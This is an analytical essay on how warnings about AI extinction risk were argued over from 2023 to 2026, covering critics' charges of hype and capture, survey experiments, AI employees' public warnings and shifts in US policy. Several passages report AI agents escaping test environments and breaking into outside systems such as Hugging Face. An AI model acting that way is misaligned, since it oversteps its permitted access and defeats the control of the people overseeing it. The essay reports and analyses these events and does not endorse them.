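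This is a serious argument about power, and it holds even if extinction is possible. A legislature has limited time, and a company facing lawsuits over stolen data would presumably rather discuss a hypothetical machine. But Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the present harms. The letter asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda", and it called for watermarks, which Gebru and colleagues acknowledged they had proposed themselves. Their objection applies better to the May statement, which mentioned no present harm. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called that statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

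Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Two weeks before signing the statement, Altman had told the US Senate that AI needed regulation, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in audits and legal fees. A company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on the licence, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue could not afford one. The larger company might welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety.

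The pause letter attracted the opposite suspicion. The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* pointed out that a freeze on systems stronger than GPT-4 would stop OpenAI and let its competitors catch up. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. His foundation was the largest listed donor to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, and he launched a rival AI company in July 2023.

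The capture theory does not easily explain what companies did next. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. The bill would have required safety tests for the largest models and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay on a forum where many readers take the danger seriously, notes that the industry broadly opposed the bill, which the governor vetoed. The heads of the largest technology companies, such as Satya Nadella of Microsoft, had mostly played down the risk of extinction all along. This is good evidence against a plot by the whole industry, but weaker evidence about any one company, which could want a licence it can afford and still fight a law that exposes it to lawsuits.

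### Panic or overdue warning

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic in a June 2023 essay. Another investor, Sarah Guo, said in 2024 that people had thought everything from trains to electricity was "the end of the world at some point". Victorian doctors did speculate that the motion of trains drove passengers mad. Newspapers gain readers from alarming stories, and a danger that everyone is talking about seems more likely than it is.

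The comparison with trains fails on one point, because the doctors feared for passengers' sanity and no comparable group of railway engineers warned that trains might kill everyone. In 2008, some members of the public feared that a new particle accelerator would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, and physicists checked and explained why it would not. In 2023, some of the most accomplished people in AI were giving the warning themselves. Humanity's record of surviving its inventions is also less reassuring than it seems, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

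A better sceptical case is that the arguments for existential risk are weak. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. In some papers, the danger depended on machines becoming conscious, and few considered who would own the infrastructure or how institutions would respond. The sample excluded books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, so it may have missed some better arguments and some worse ones. The review is also unreliable about who holds which views, since it credits Andreessen, who dismisses extinction risk, with helping to bring the extinction agenda to Washington.

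Others thought the warnings were overdue. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and the philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the letter, replied in *Big bang, low bar*. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that standard, the fears could be speculative, as *Nature* had called them, and still not be improbable enough to dismiss.

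Price's principle is sound, but it needs a limit, or anyone could claim public attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. The black hole would have been as bad as anything people fear from AI, but physicists could rule it out because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines more capable than people. People who accept Price's argument will see this as a reason to act now, while those who agree with Bareis and colleagues will want better arguments first.

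### Forums, prizes and money

Critics also asked how a once obscure idea had reached presidents and prime ministers so quickly. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community that had developed the idea. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. Ahmed and colleagues found that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions held the community together.

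They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job at a technology company because of what she has read. In her spare time she follows research on the same forums. At each step she meets people who went through the same process. If the forecasters, the researchers and the donors all belong to one community, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

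Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt that November. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Many interests pay for advice in Washington, but a legislator who hears the same warning from several advisers may not know that one donor paid for them all.

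This helps explain how officials came across the idea and why some organisations were ready when ChatGPT appeared. It doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio, who had made their careers in ordinary machine learning, took up the idea. The community's largest new source of money, FTX, also collapsed just before public interest took off, and the idea spread anyway.

An insular field may also fail to catch its own errors. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. The sample is very small, and without a comparison group it can't show that the rest of AI research does better. The field has since broadened. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes safety researchers taking up governance and the study of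 whole systems in response to such criticism. It also describes their relations with ethics researchers, which range from open confrontation to attempts at cooperation.

### Testing the claim of distraction

Whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms is partly an empirical question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that differences in writing would not affect the results. In the first experiment, people then rated what AI was capable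 of causing. In the second experiment, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they answered all three questions.

On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could easily be chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. All the groups in the third experiment still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

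One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After an adjustment for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would be expected to pass an unadjusted test by chance even if none were true.

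The researchers do not seem to have favoured the worried side. Hoes called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, in a post reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

The experiments are fairly strong evidence that a few headlines don't make the public complacent about bias or lost jobs. They don't test the claim Gebru and colleagues cared about most, which is about the attention of lawmakers and the press. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, so hearings on extinction leave less of it for surveillance. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament, and two months later Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Measuring what such events displaced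 would require records of hearings, budgets and laws.

### Crying wolf

Some people in the safety community worried that the attention AI risk had won in the spring of 2023 would backfire. In online discussions that year, they imagined a 2028 in which AI was useful and caused the familiar harms but no catastrophe. Politicians who had spoken about extinction would be embarrassed, and the ethics researchers would seem to have been right all along. Getting attention would then be harder, perhaps just as AI was becoming dangerous. They suggested saying openly that the danger might be decades away, and not assuming that most researchers agreed with the well-known figures. Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the worry silly.

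Another 2023 post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, expected frightening incidents to help. The hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that February had already made some sceptics more concerned. But the post also warned of polarisation, because many Americans had grown more sceptical about climate change even as scientists came to agree on it.

For about two years the fear of crying wolf looked justified. Companies kept training models more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed. In December 2024 Roose, who had reported on the extinction statement, said that people were starting to discount the warnings for this reason. In the 2025 post *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap mocked campaigners for still demanding a pause two years after the proposed six-month pause had failed to happen. In August 2025 David Sacks declared that the doomers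 were wrong.

No forecast had failed, though few people who remember a warning also remember its time limit. Neither letter gave a date, and Hinton had expected machines smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) argued that the worry about extinction had become harder to dismiss because chatbots seemed to be driving some users into psychosis. In this argument, present harms made talk of extinction more believable, whereas in the scenario set in 2028 they would make it look foolish. The inference is loose, since a chatbot that encourages a delusion is very different from one that escapes human control.

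In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, Fortune (2026) reported that anxiety about AI had reached an all-time high and that the break-in had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Some of the anxiety has other causes. A second Fortune (2026) article cites a poll in which 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health moved the public more than extinction did.

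The early alarms seem to have made warnings about AI somewhat less credible in 2024 and 2025, and a real incident restored much of the lost credibility. If several years now pass without another incident, the warnings of 2026 could lose credibility in the same way.

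## Employees of AI companies, from silence to public warnings, 2024 to 2026

The chief executives who signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 risked little, but an employee who wanted to say something more specific could lose a great deal of money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

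Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report appeared, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company soon released most former employees from the promise.

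A clause like this can mislead outsiders even if the company never enforces it. Suppose ten researchers leave, six of them are worried, and five of those six sign to protect their shares. The public hears one complaint from ten departures and may conclude that the other nine saw nothing wrong.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop demanding promises of silence and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and outside experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who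 still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name.

Some people kept quiet because they were afraid of sounding foolish. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argued that worried people often talk about AI as if they were ashamed of their opinion, and that listeners notice the shame and conclude that the opinion is silly. Soares is the president of MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The most they said was that AI might one day help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that self-improving AI might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

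If the guests shared the official's fear, they were behaving like the people in the smoke-filled room. But Soares's evidence is mostly about outsiders. He asked seven national security professionals to endorse his book, and five praised it strongly. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised it in private would not do so in public. Soares also drew the opposite lesson from the failure of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to a friend who had helped draft it. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought that such mild demands made the talk of catastrophe look insincere. He acknowledged that the veto was consistent with both views.

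Someone who replied to Soares objected to his advice to present the danger as obvious. Listeners who don't find it obvious may feel they aren't allowed to say so, and will then hide their doubts much as the dinner guests hid their fears.

### A pledge to walk out together

An employee who overcomes embarrassment still has little reason to stop work alone, since a colleague will carry on. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, proposes a pledge meant to solve this. Employees would promise to stop making AI more capable for some number of months if at least N employees at every leading company made the same promise. They could take leave, or come to work and do only safety research. Until enough people had signed, a website would keep their names secret and publish a count for each company under a label such as "Org. A".

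This pledge applies a threshold model. In Granovetter's riot, nothing happens unless somebody has a threshold of zero and breaks the first window. Suppose 60 researchers at a company would each stop work as part of a group of at least 50, and nobody there would stop in a smaller group. If they have to act one at a time, they all keep working. But if all 60 stopped on the same day, each would see that the group was large enough and would have no reason to go back. Zero and 60 are therefore both equilibria, and a pledge with N set at 50 lets the researchers move from zero to 60 without anyone going first.

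The organisers' choice of N matters a lot. If N were 20, the 60 researchers would refuse to sign, because they might end up in a walkout of only 20. They could sign safely with N at 80, but the walkout would never happen. The proposal begins with a survey of employees, which could help find a number that works.

Requiring every company to take part makes success much less likely. The proposal lists seven, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had an independent 70% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it about 8% of the time (0.7⁷). But companies left out could overtake the rest during a year-long halt. One commenter estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders.

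The pledge also faced practical obstacles. Employees on American H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were fired. Nobody had worked out how to confirm where a signatory worked without some risk that the employer would find out. The published counts might be too high, since a promise has no consequences until the total gets close to N, and people whose circumstances changed could withdraw. The writer wanted feedback and was not in a position to run the pledge.

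### 1,171 signatures

Two months later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies did act together, though they took on a much smaller commitment. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities might grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace of this work, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

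The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman and other industry leaders said they also supported pacing AI development, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Employees who spoke out in 2024 had criticised their employers, but an Anthropic employee who signed in July 2026 was agreeing with the company's chief executive.

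People could still sign anonymously, and many did. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 267 (24%) were anonymous and gave only an employer. The share had been 46% in the much smaller "right to warn" letter. It is a little surprising that about a quarter of the signatories hid their names from a statement their own leaders had endorsed. Some may have been worried about future employers, immigration officials or online abuse. Anonymous signatures add to the total, but a worried employee can't learn from them which colleagues agree.

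Anthropic employees made up 533 of the signers on that copy (47%), compared with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included a recruiter and some sales staff, so not all of them were experts. The list also did not show how many employees saw the statement and decided not to sign.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later became chief scientist of a rival, Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This aim is sensible if each company will slow down only when the others do, and a public list shows executives which of their rivals have signed. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

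A few signatories were blunter than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Matthew Rahtz, who in 2017 had described his unease as a newcomer to AI, was now a staff research engineer at Google. He wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock", even though he had spent three years measuring what AI systems could do.

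### September 2026

On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay calling for extreme caution. Based on internal results, he expected that progress might extend to AI that improves itself, and he worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences. On 8 September his colleague Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," and added that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes his post.

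Hours later, on the evening of the 8th in California, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

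Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported Coxon's view that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company. Coxon also thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake.

His claim that executives and senior researchers softened their language in public but expressed fear in private is the most direct testimony of preference falsification in this period. It fits Amodei less well, because he had already publicly put the odds of a catastrophe at 10–25%.

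Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the next day that Coxon had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. He had been there for four months and needed to stay for six. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he could have waited eight or nine weeks for his first shares to vest. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he was attacking that company too. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

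Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's message about what AI developers believed, according to the times Zeteo reproduced. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

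Hubinger's figure soon changed as other people repeated it. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) gave it as more than 10% "this decade", which ends about four years after the post, while Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years, the chance in the first four would be less than half the ten-year figure.

During the following day more employees joined in:

- Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on overseeing AI, wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it could happen within a few years but gave no probability.
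- Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, called Coxon's fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers".
- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was. He thought that people would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current "frankly terrifying pace".
- Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.
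- Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were scared and not engaged in clever marketing.

That evening Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. In a warning that Chivers reported on 10 September, Paul Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of losing control but gave no number. Christiano, Amodei and several others had written the 2016 paper on concrete safety problems.

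These people agreed less than some coverage suggested. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counted seven insiders who, over four days, had warned of extinction. One was Jonathan Richard Schwarz, formerly of DeepMind, whose quoted complaint was about the concentration of power in a few companies. Another was Pachocki, whose quoted passage was about being unprepared and did not mention extinction.

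By 12 September the chief executives Amodei and Altman were also urging caution, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. Amodei called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. He also said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, as paddo pointed out. Coxon said they disagreed because he thought the United States and China might negotiate an end to the race and Anthropic's leaders did not.

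Altman and Elon Musk accepted Amodei's proposal to place independent monitors inside AI companies, and the White House accord followed on 29 September. The same day, Reuters reported on videos that Palisade Research, a safety group, had collected from current and former employees. The Jerusalem Post ran the story as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In one video, Nanda put the chance of human extinction from AI at "at least 10%" and called that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said that the companies exaggerated how much they needed to coordinate and that anyone doing something very dangerous should simply slow down.

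### The models that stayed inside

Two months later, the argument had moved to unreleased models. On 24 November, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources, which Wright (2026) summarised for Gizmodo in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*. According to the report, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that the strongest internal models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and some had begun to suspect that their leaders cared more about winning. Some researchers thought the companies should stop training new models. Others were confident that people would always be able to outwit and control AI, however capable it became.

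OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face shows this is true, because it started in an internal test.

In September, employees said under their own names that AI might kill everyone, but in November they wanted anonymity to discuss whether their company should release a particular model. Confidentiality agreements probably explain part of this, but the contrast suggests that the September warnings made it much safer to express a general fear than to criticise an employer's specific decision. Two dozen sources are also a tiny share of two large companies' staff, and people who talk to reporters tend to be the unhappy ones.

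### Why so many people spoke at once

The September warnings look like a preference cascade. Zeteo's writers read them this way and thought the employees seemed to have been holding in their fears. If so, the employees must have been worried for some time and kept quiet because speaking out seemed risky.

There is good evidence for the first condition, but less for the second. Coxon, Hubinger, Wolfe and Nanda had all signed the July statement, which mentioned a "real risk" that AI would outrun human control. Nanda had also signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024. In April 2023, Christiano had publicly estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Most of the people who became famous for speaking out in September were safety researchers, and their colleagues would have expected them to be worried. They did become blunter. Readers of the July statement could have thought its signatories feared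 something milder than everybody's death, but that was much harder to believe after Hubinger's post.

The speed of the replies also suggests a cascade. Nobody learned anything new about AI in the 83 minutes between Coxon's message and Hubinger's, so Hubinger was reacting to Coxon. He may have felt safer because someone else had spoken first, or wanted to answer a message about his own company. The early speakers also had relatively little to lose, as threshold models predict. Coxon had already resigned, and Hubinger's job was to study the danger.

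But a cascade that started with Coxon can't explain the warnings from Pachocki and Clark, who wrote before he did. Both held senior positions at OpenAI and had access to unreleased models, and Clark described a doubt that was new to him. This fits the simplest rival explanation, that employees became more worried because the news got worse. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. Amodei told CBS that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress, and Rahtz had been shocked by the pace in July. These people said they had changed their minds, whereas people in a preference cascade reveal opinions they already held.

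Employees had known about the break-ins for weeks by 8 September, so the break-ins don't explain the exact timing. CNN's interviews with staff, excerpted by Slashdot, suggest another reason for urgency. Some employees expected AI to be able to do their jobs soon, and a company that can replace its researchers has less reason to listen to them. If they were right, waiting for more colleagues to speak first would have become riskier over time.

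The break-ins do help to explain why the public listened. When Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, he also accused the company of neglecting safety. He was much better known in the field than Coxon, but by paddo's count Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had made people more receptive to such warnings than before.

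Coxon gave the public little new evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he produced no emails or screenshots and named no project that anyone could shut down. Her criticism is fair if he meant to expose wrongdoing. But his main claim was about what his colleagues believed, and some of them publicly confirmed it within a day.

David Sacks instead suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported on 16 September in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. There was some planning. Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, noted that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert guessed that Coxon had asked safety groups to spread his message, but he called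 the result opportunistic rather than a conspiracy and thought that nobody involved had expected it to travel so far.

Planning can explain why the message reached so many people, but people also plan how to announce things they sincerely believe. The stronger charge, that the fear was feigned, requires employees of competing companies to have joined in the pretense and Coxon to have given up his shares for it. Nobody has published messages that show this. The best evidence for a commercial motive is that Amodei embraced the warning within days, two months before his company went public. But hearing that Anthropic's product might be powerful enough to end the world could have frightened investors off as easily as it impressed them, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be very unlikely to encourage such a warning.

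The timing of some statements depends on campaigners. Palisade chose when to release its videos, so Nanda's appearance three weeks after Coxon's resignation doesn't show that he needed that time, or his colleagues' example, to find the courage to speak.

Lambert also argued that the employees might sincerely share a mistaken view. He and his friends outside the leading companies found that people at OpenAI, and especially at Anthropic, worked with a "religious energy" and had lost touch with how others saw the technology. He thought many of these researchers trusted their next forecast too much because they had bet on AI early and repeatedly been right. Lambert expected automated research to speed up progress much less than they did, because AI remains weak at some kinds of reasoning and organisations can only move so fast. He thought human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing,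 but took AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously.

Anthropic employees accounted for 47% of the July signatures. The company's culture may have encouraged worry, worried people may have chosen to work there, or staff may have found it easier to sign after their chief executive had. Wang's remark that the fear was common among her peers is consistent with all three explanations. After Amodei sided with Coxon, Anthropic employees who thought the danger exaggerated had more reason to keep quiet than those who were frightened. Warnings from the company after 12 September are therefore weaker evidence of what its staff privately believed.

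Former employees are useful witnesses because they no longer have to please a manager. Turner and Irving had both left the companies they warned about, Turner about three months earlier. If office pressure alone had produced their fear, some of it should have worn off. But they may have kept the same friends, and a former researcher told CNN that the danger was a common subject at parties in Silicon Valley. The Axios report is better evidence against complete conformity, because some researchers inside the companies were still arguing that people would stay in control.

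The walkout proposal of May 2026 recommended a confidential survey of employees at the leading companies. Adding questions about how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and what they expected their colleagues to answer, could have revealed hidden worry. If the news had changed people's minds, repeating the survey in September would have produced higher estimates than in May. Even then, the results could not have shown whether employees who agreed had persuaded one another or had drawn the same conclusion from looking at the same unreleased models.

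## The US government's changing position on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, five months after the heads of three leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Any company that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. Probably no model then in use had reached that threshold. The order targeted models that could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and models that could evade human control through deception. In 2016 the White House had advised that long-term fears about AI should have little effect on policy.

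Two days later Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test new models. Neither the order nor the declaration gave a government the power to block a model's release, so officials were still mostly asking companies for information.

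### The turn away from safety

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* adds that Vance suspected that companies asking for regulation were trying to crush future competitors. Critics of OpenAI had voiced the same suspicion in 2023. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

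Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Both institutes kept testing models, and the British one kept studying how people might lose control of AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for research on controlling AI systems. Officials avoided the word "safety", which they now associated with their opponents, but continued much of the work.

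David Sacks rejected "Doomer narratives" in an August 2025 post, which Axios covered. He argued that five American companies were competing closely, so no single one had gained all the power, and that open models offered 80–90% of the capability of the best models at 10–20% of the cost. He expected many specialised products instead of one superintelligence. He also said AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, so people had to prompt them, check the output and repeat the process. He acknowledged that the situation could change.

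Most of these are good arguments against the fear that one company would dominate, and several companies still compete at the top in December 2026. Only the point about objectives concerns whether people can control what those companies build. It was a fair description of most products in 2025, but within a year OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Competition may even make control harder, as the employees who signed the July 2026 statement warned.

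In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion from a few rich donors to manufacture Americans' widespread distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the money behind hundreds of organisations largely to a small circle of effective altruists. He also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

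The donors did make the grants, but the $1 billion includes research as well as campaigning. The poll can't show what the money achieved, because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely people criticise a technology their government promotes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors had manufactured public distrust, people should have worried mainly about extinction, the risk the donors were paying to publicise.

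The charge may have had more effect inside the government. An official who warned of the danger in late 2025 risked sounding like part of a plot that a senior White House adviser had just denounced. Nobody has published private messages or a survey showing how many officials kept quiet for this reason.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei complained about these swings in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that politicians who had talked about AI's risks in 2023 and 2024 were now talking about its opportunities, although the danger did not depend on what was fashionable and had come closer. Amodei had a company to defend, and Sacks had accused it of fearmongering the previous October. But he was right that the change of tone did not follow any discovery about how to make advanced AI safe.

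### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Since criminals could use such a model to attack banks or hospitals, Anthropic offered it to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could repair their software first.

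On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they had called the meeting at short notice. Three days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials "have figured everything out".

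On 30 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the White House went further and opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to show the government their models before release, for review by the renamed American institute. This looked very much like the system Trump had abolished, as Platformer noted. Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

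Earlier warnings required officials to accept a forecast, while the flaws Mythos found were already in the software their banks used. Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, but it could hardly have invented the three flaws it described, since the programs' maintainers had repaired them.

Mythos was much weaker evidence about loss of control. Officials feared what hostile governments and criminals would do with the model, and someone can fear that while still thinking that a machine escaping human control is science fiction. Officials also did not share all of Anthropic's safety concerns. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some officials were now removing Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to get Mythos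 into more agencies.

### A cancelled signing and a ban

By May, Sacks had left his post as AI adviser for a seat on the president's council of science advisers. The White House had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity and invited company leaders to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. It called the event off about three hours before the start, when some of the leaders were already flying in.

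*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies and let China overtake them. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One Axios source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

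That remark is about who supported the order, not its contents, which were mild. Most of the draft required government agencies to defend their own computers. A company could choose to show the government a powerful model up to 90 days before release, and one clause ruled out compulsory licences. Fourteen months of official ridicule had made "doomer" a damaging label, even for a measure that the treasury secretary reportedly wanted.

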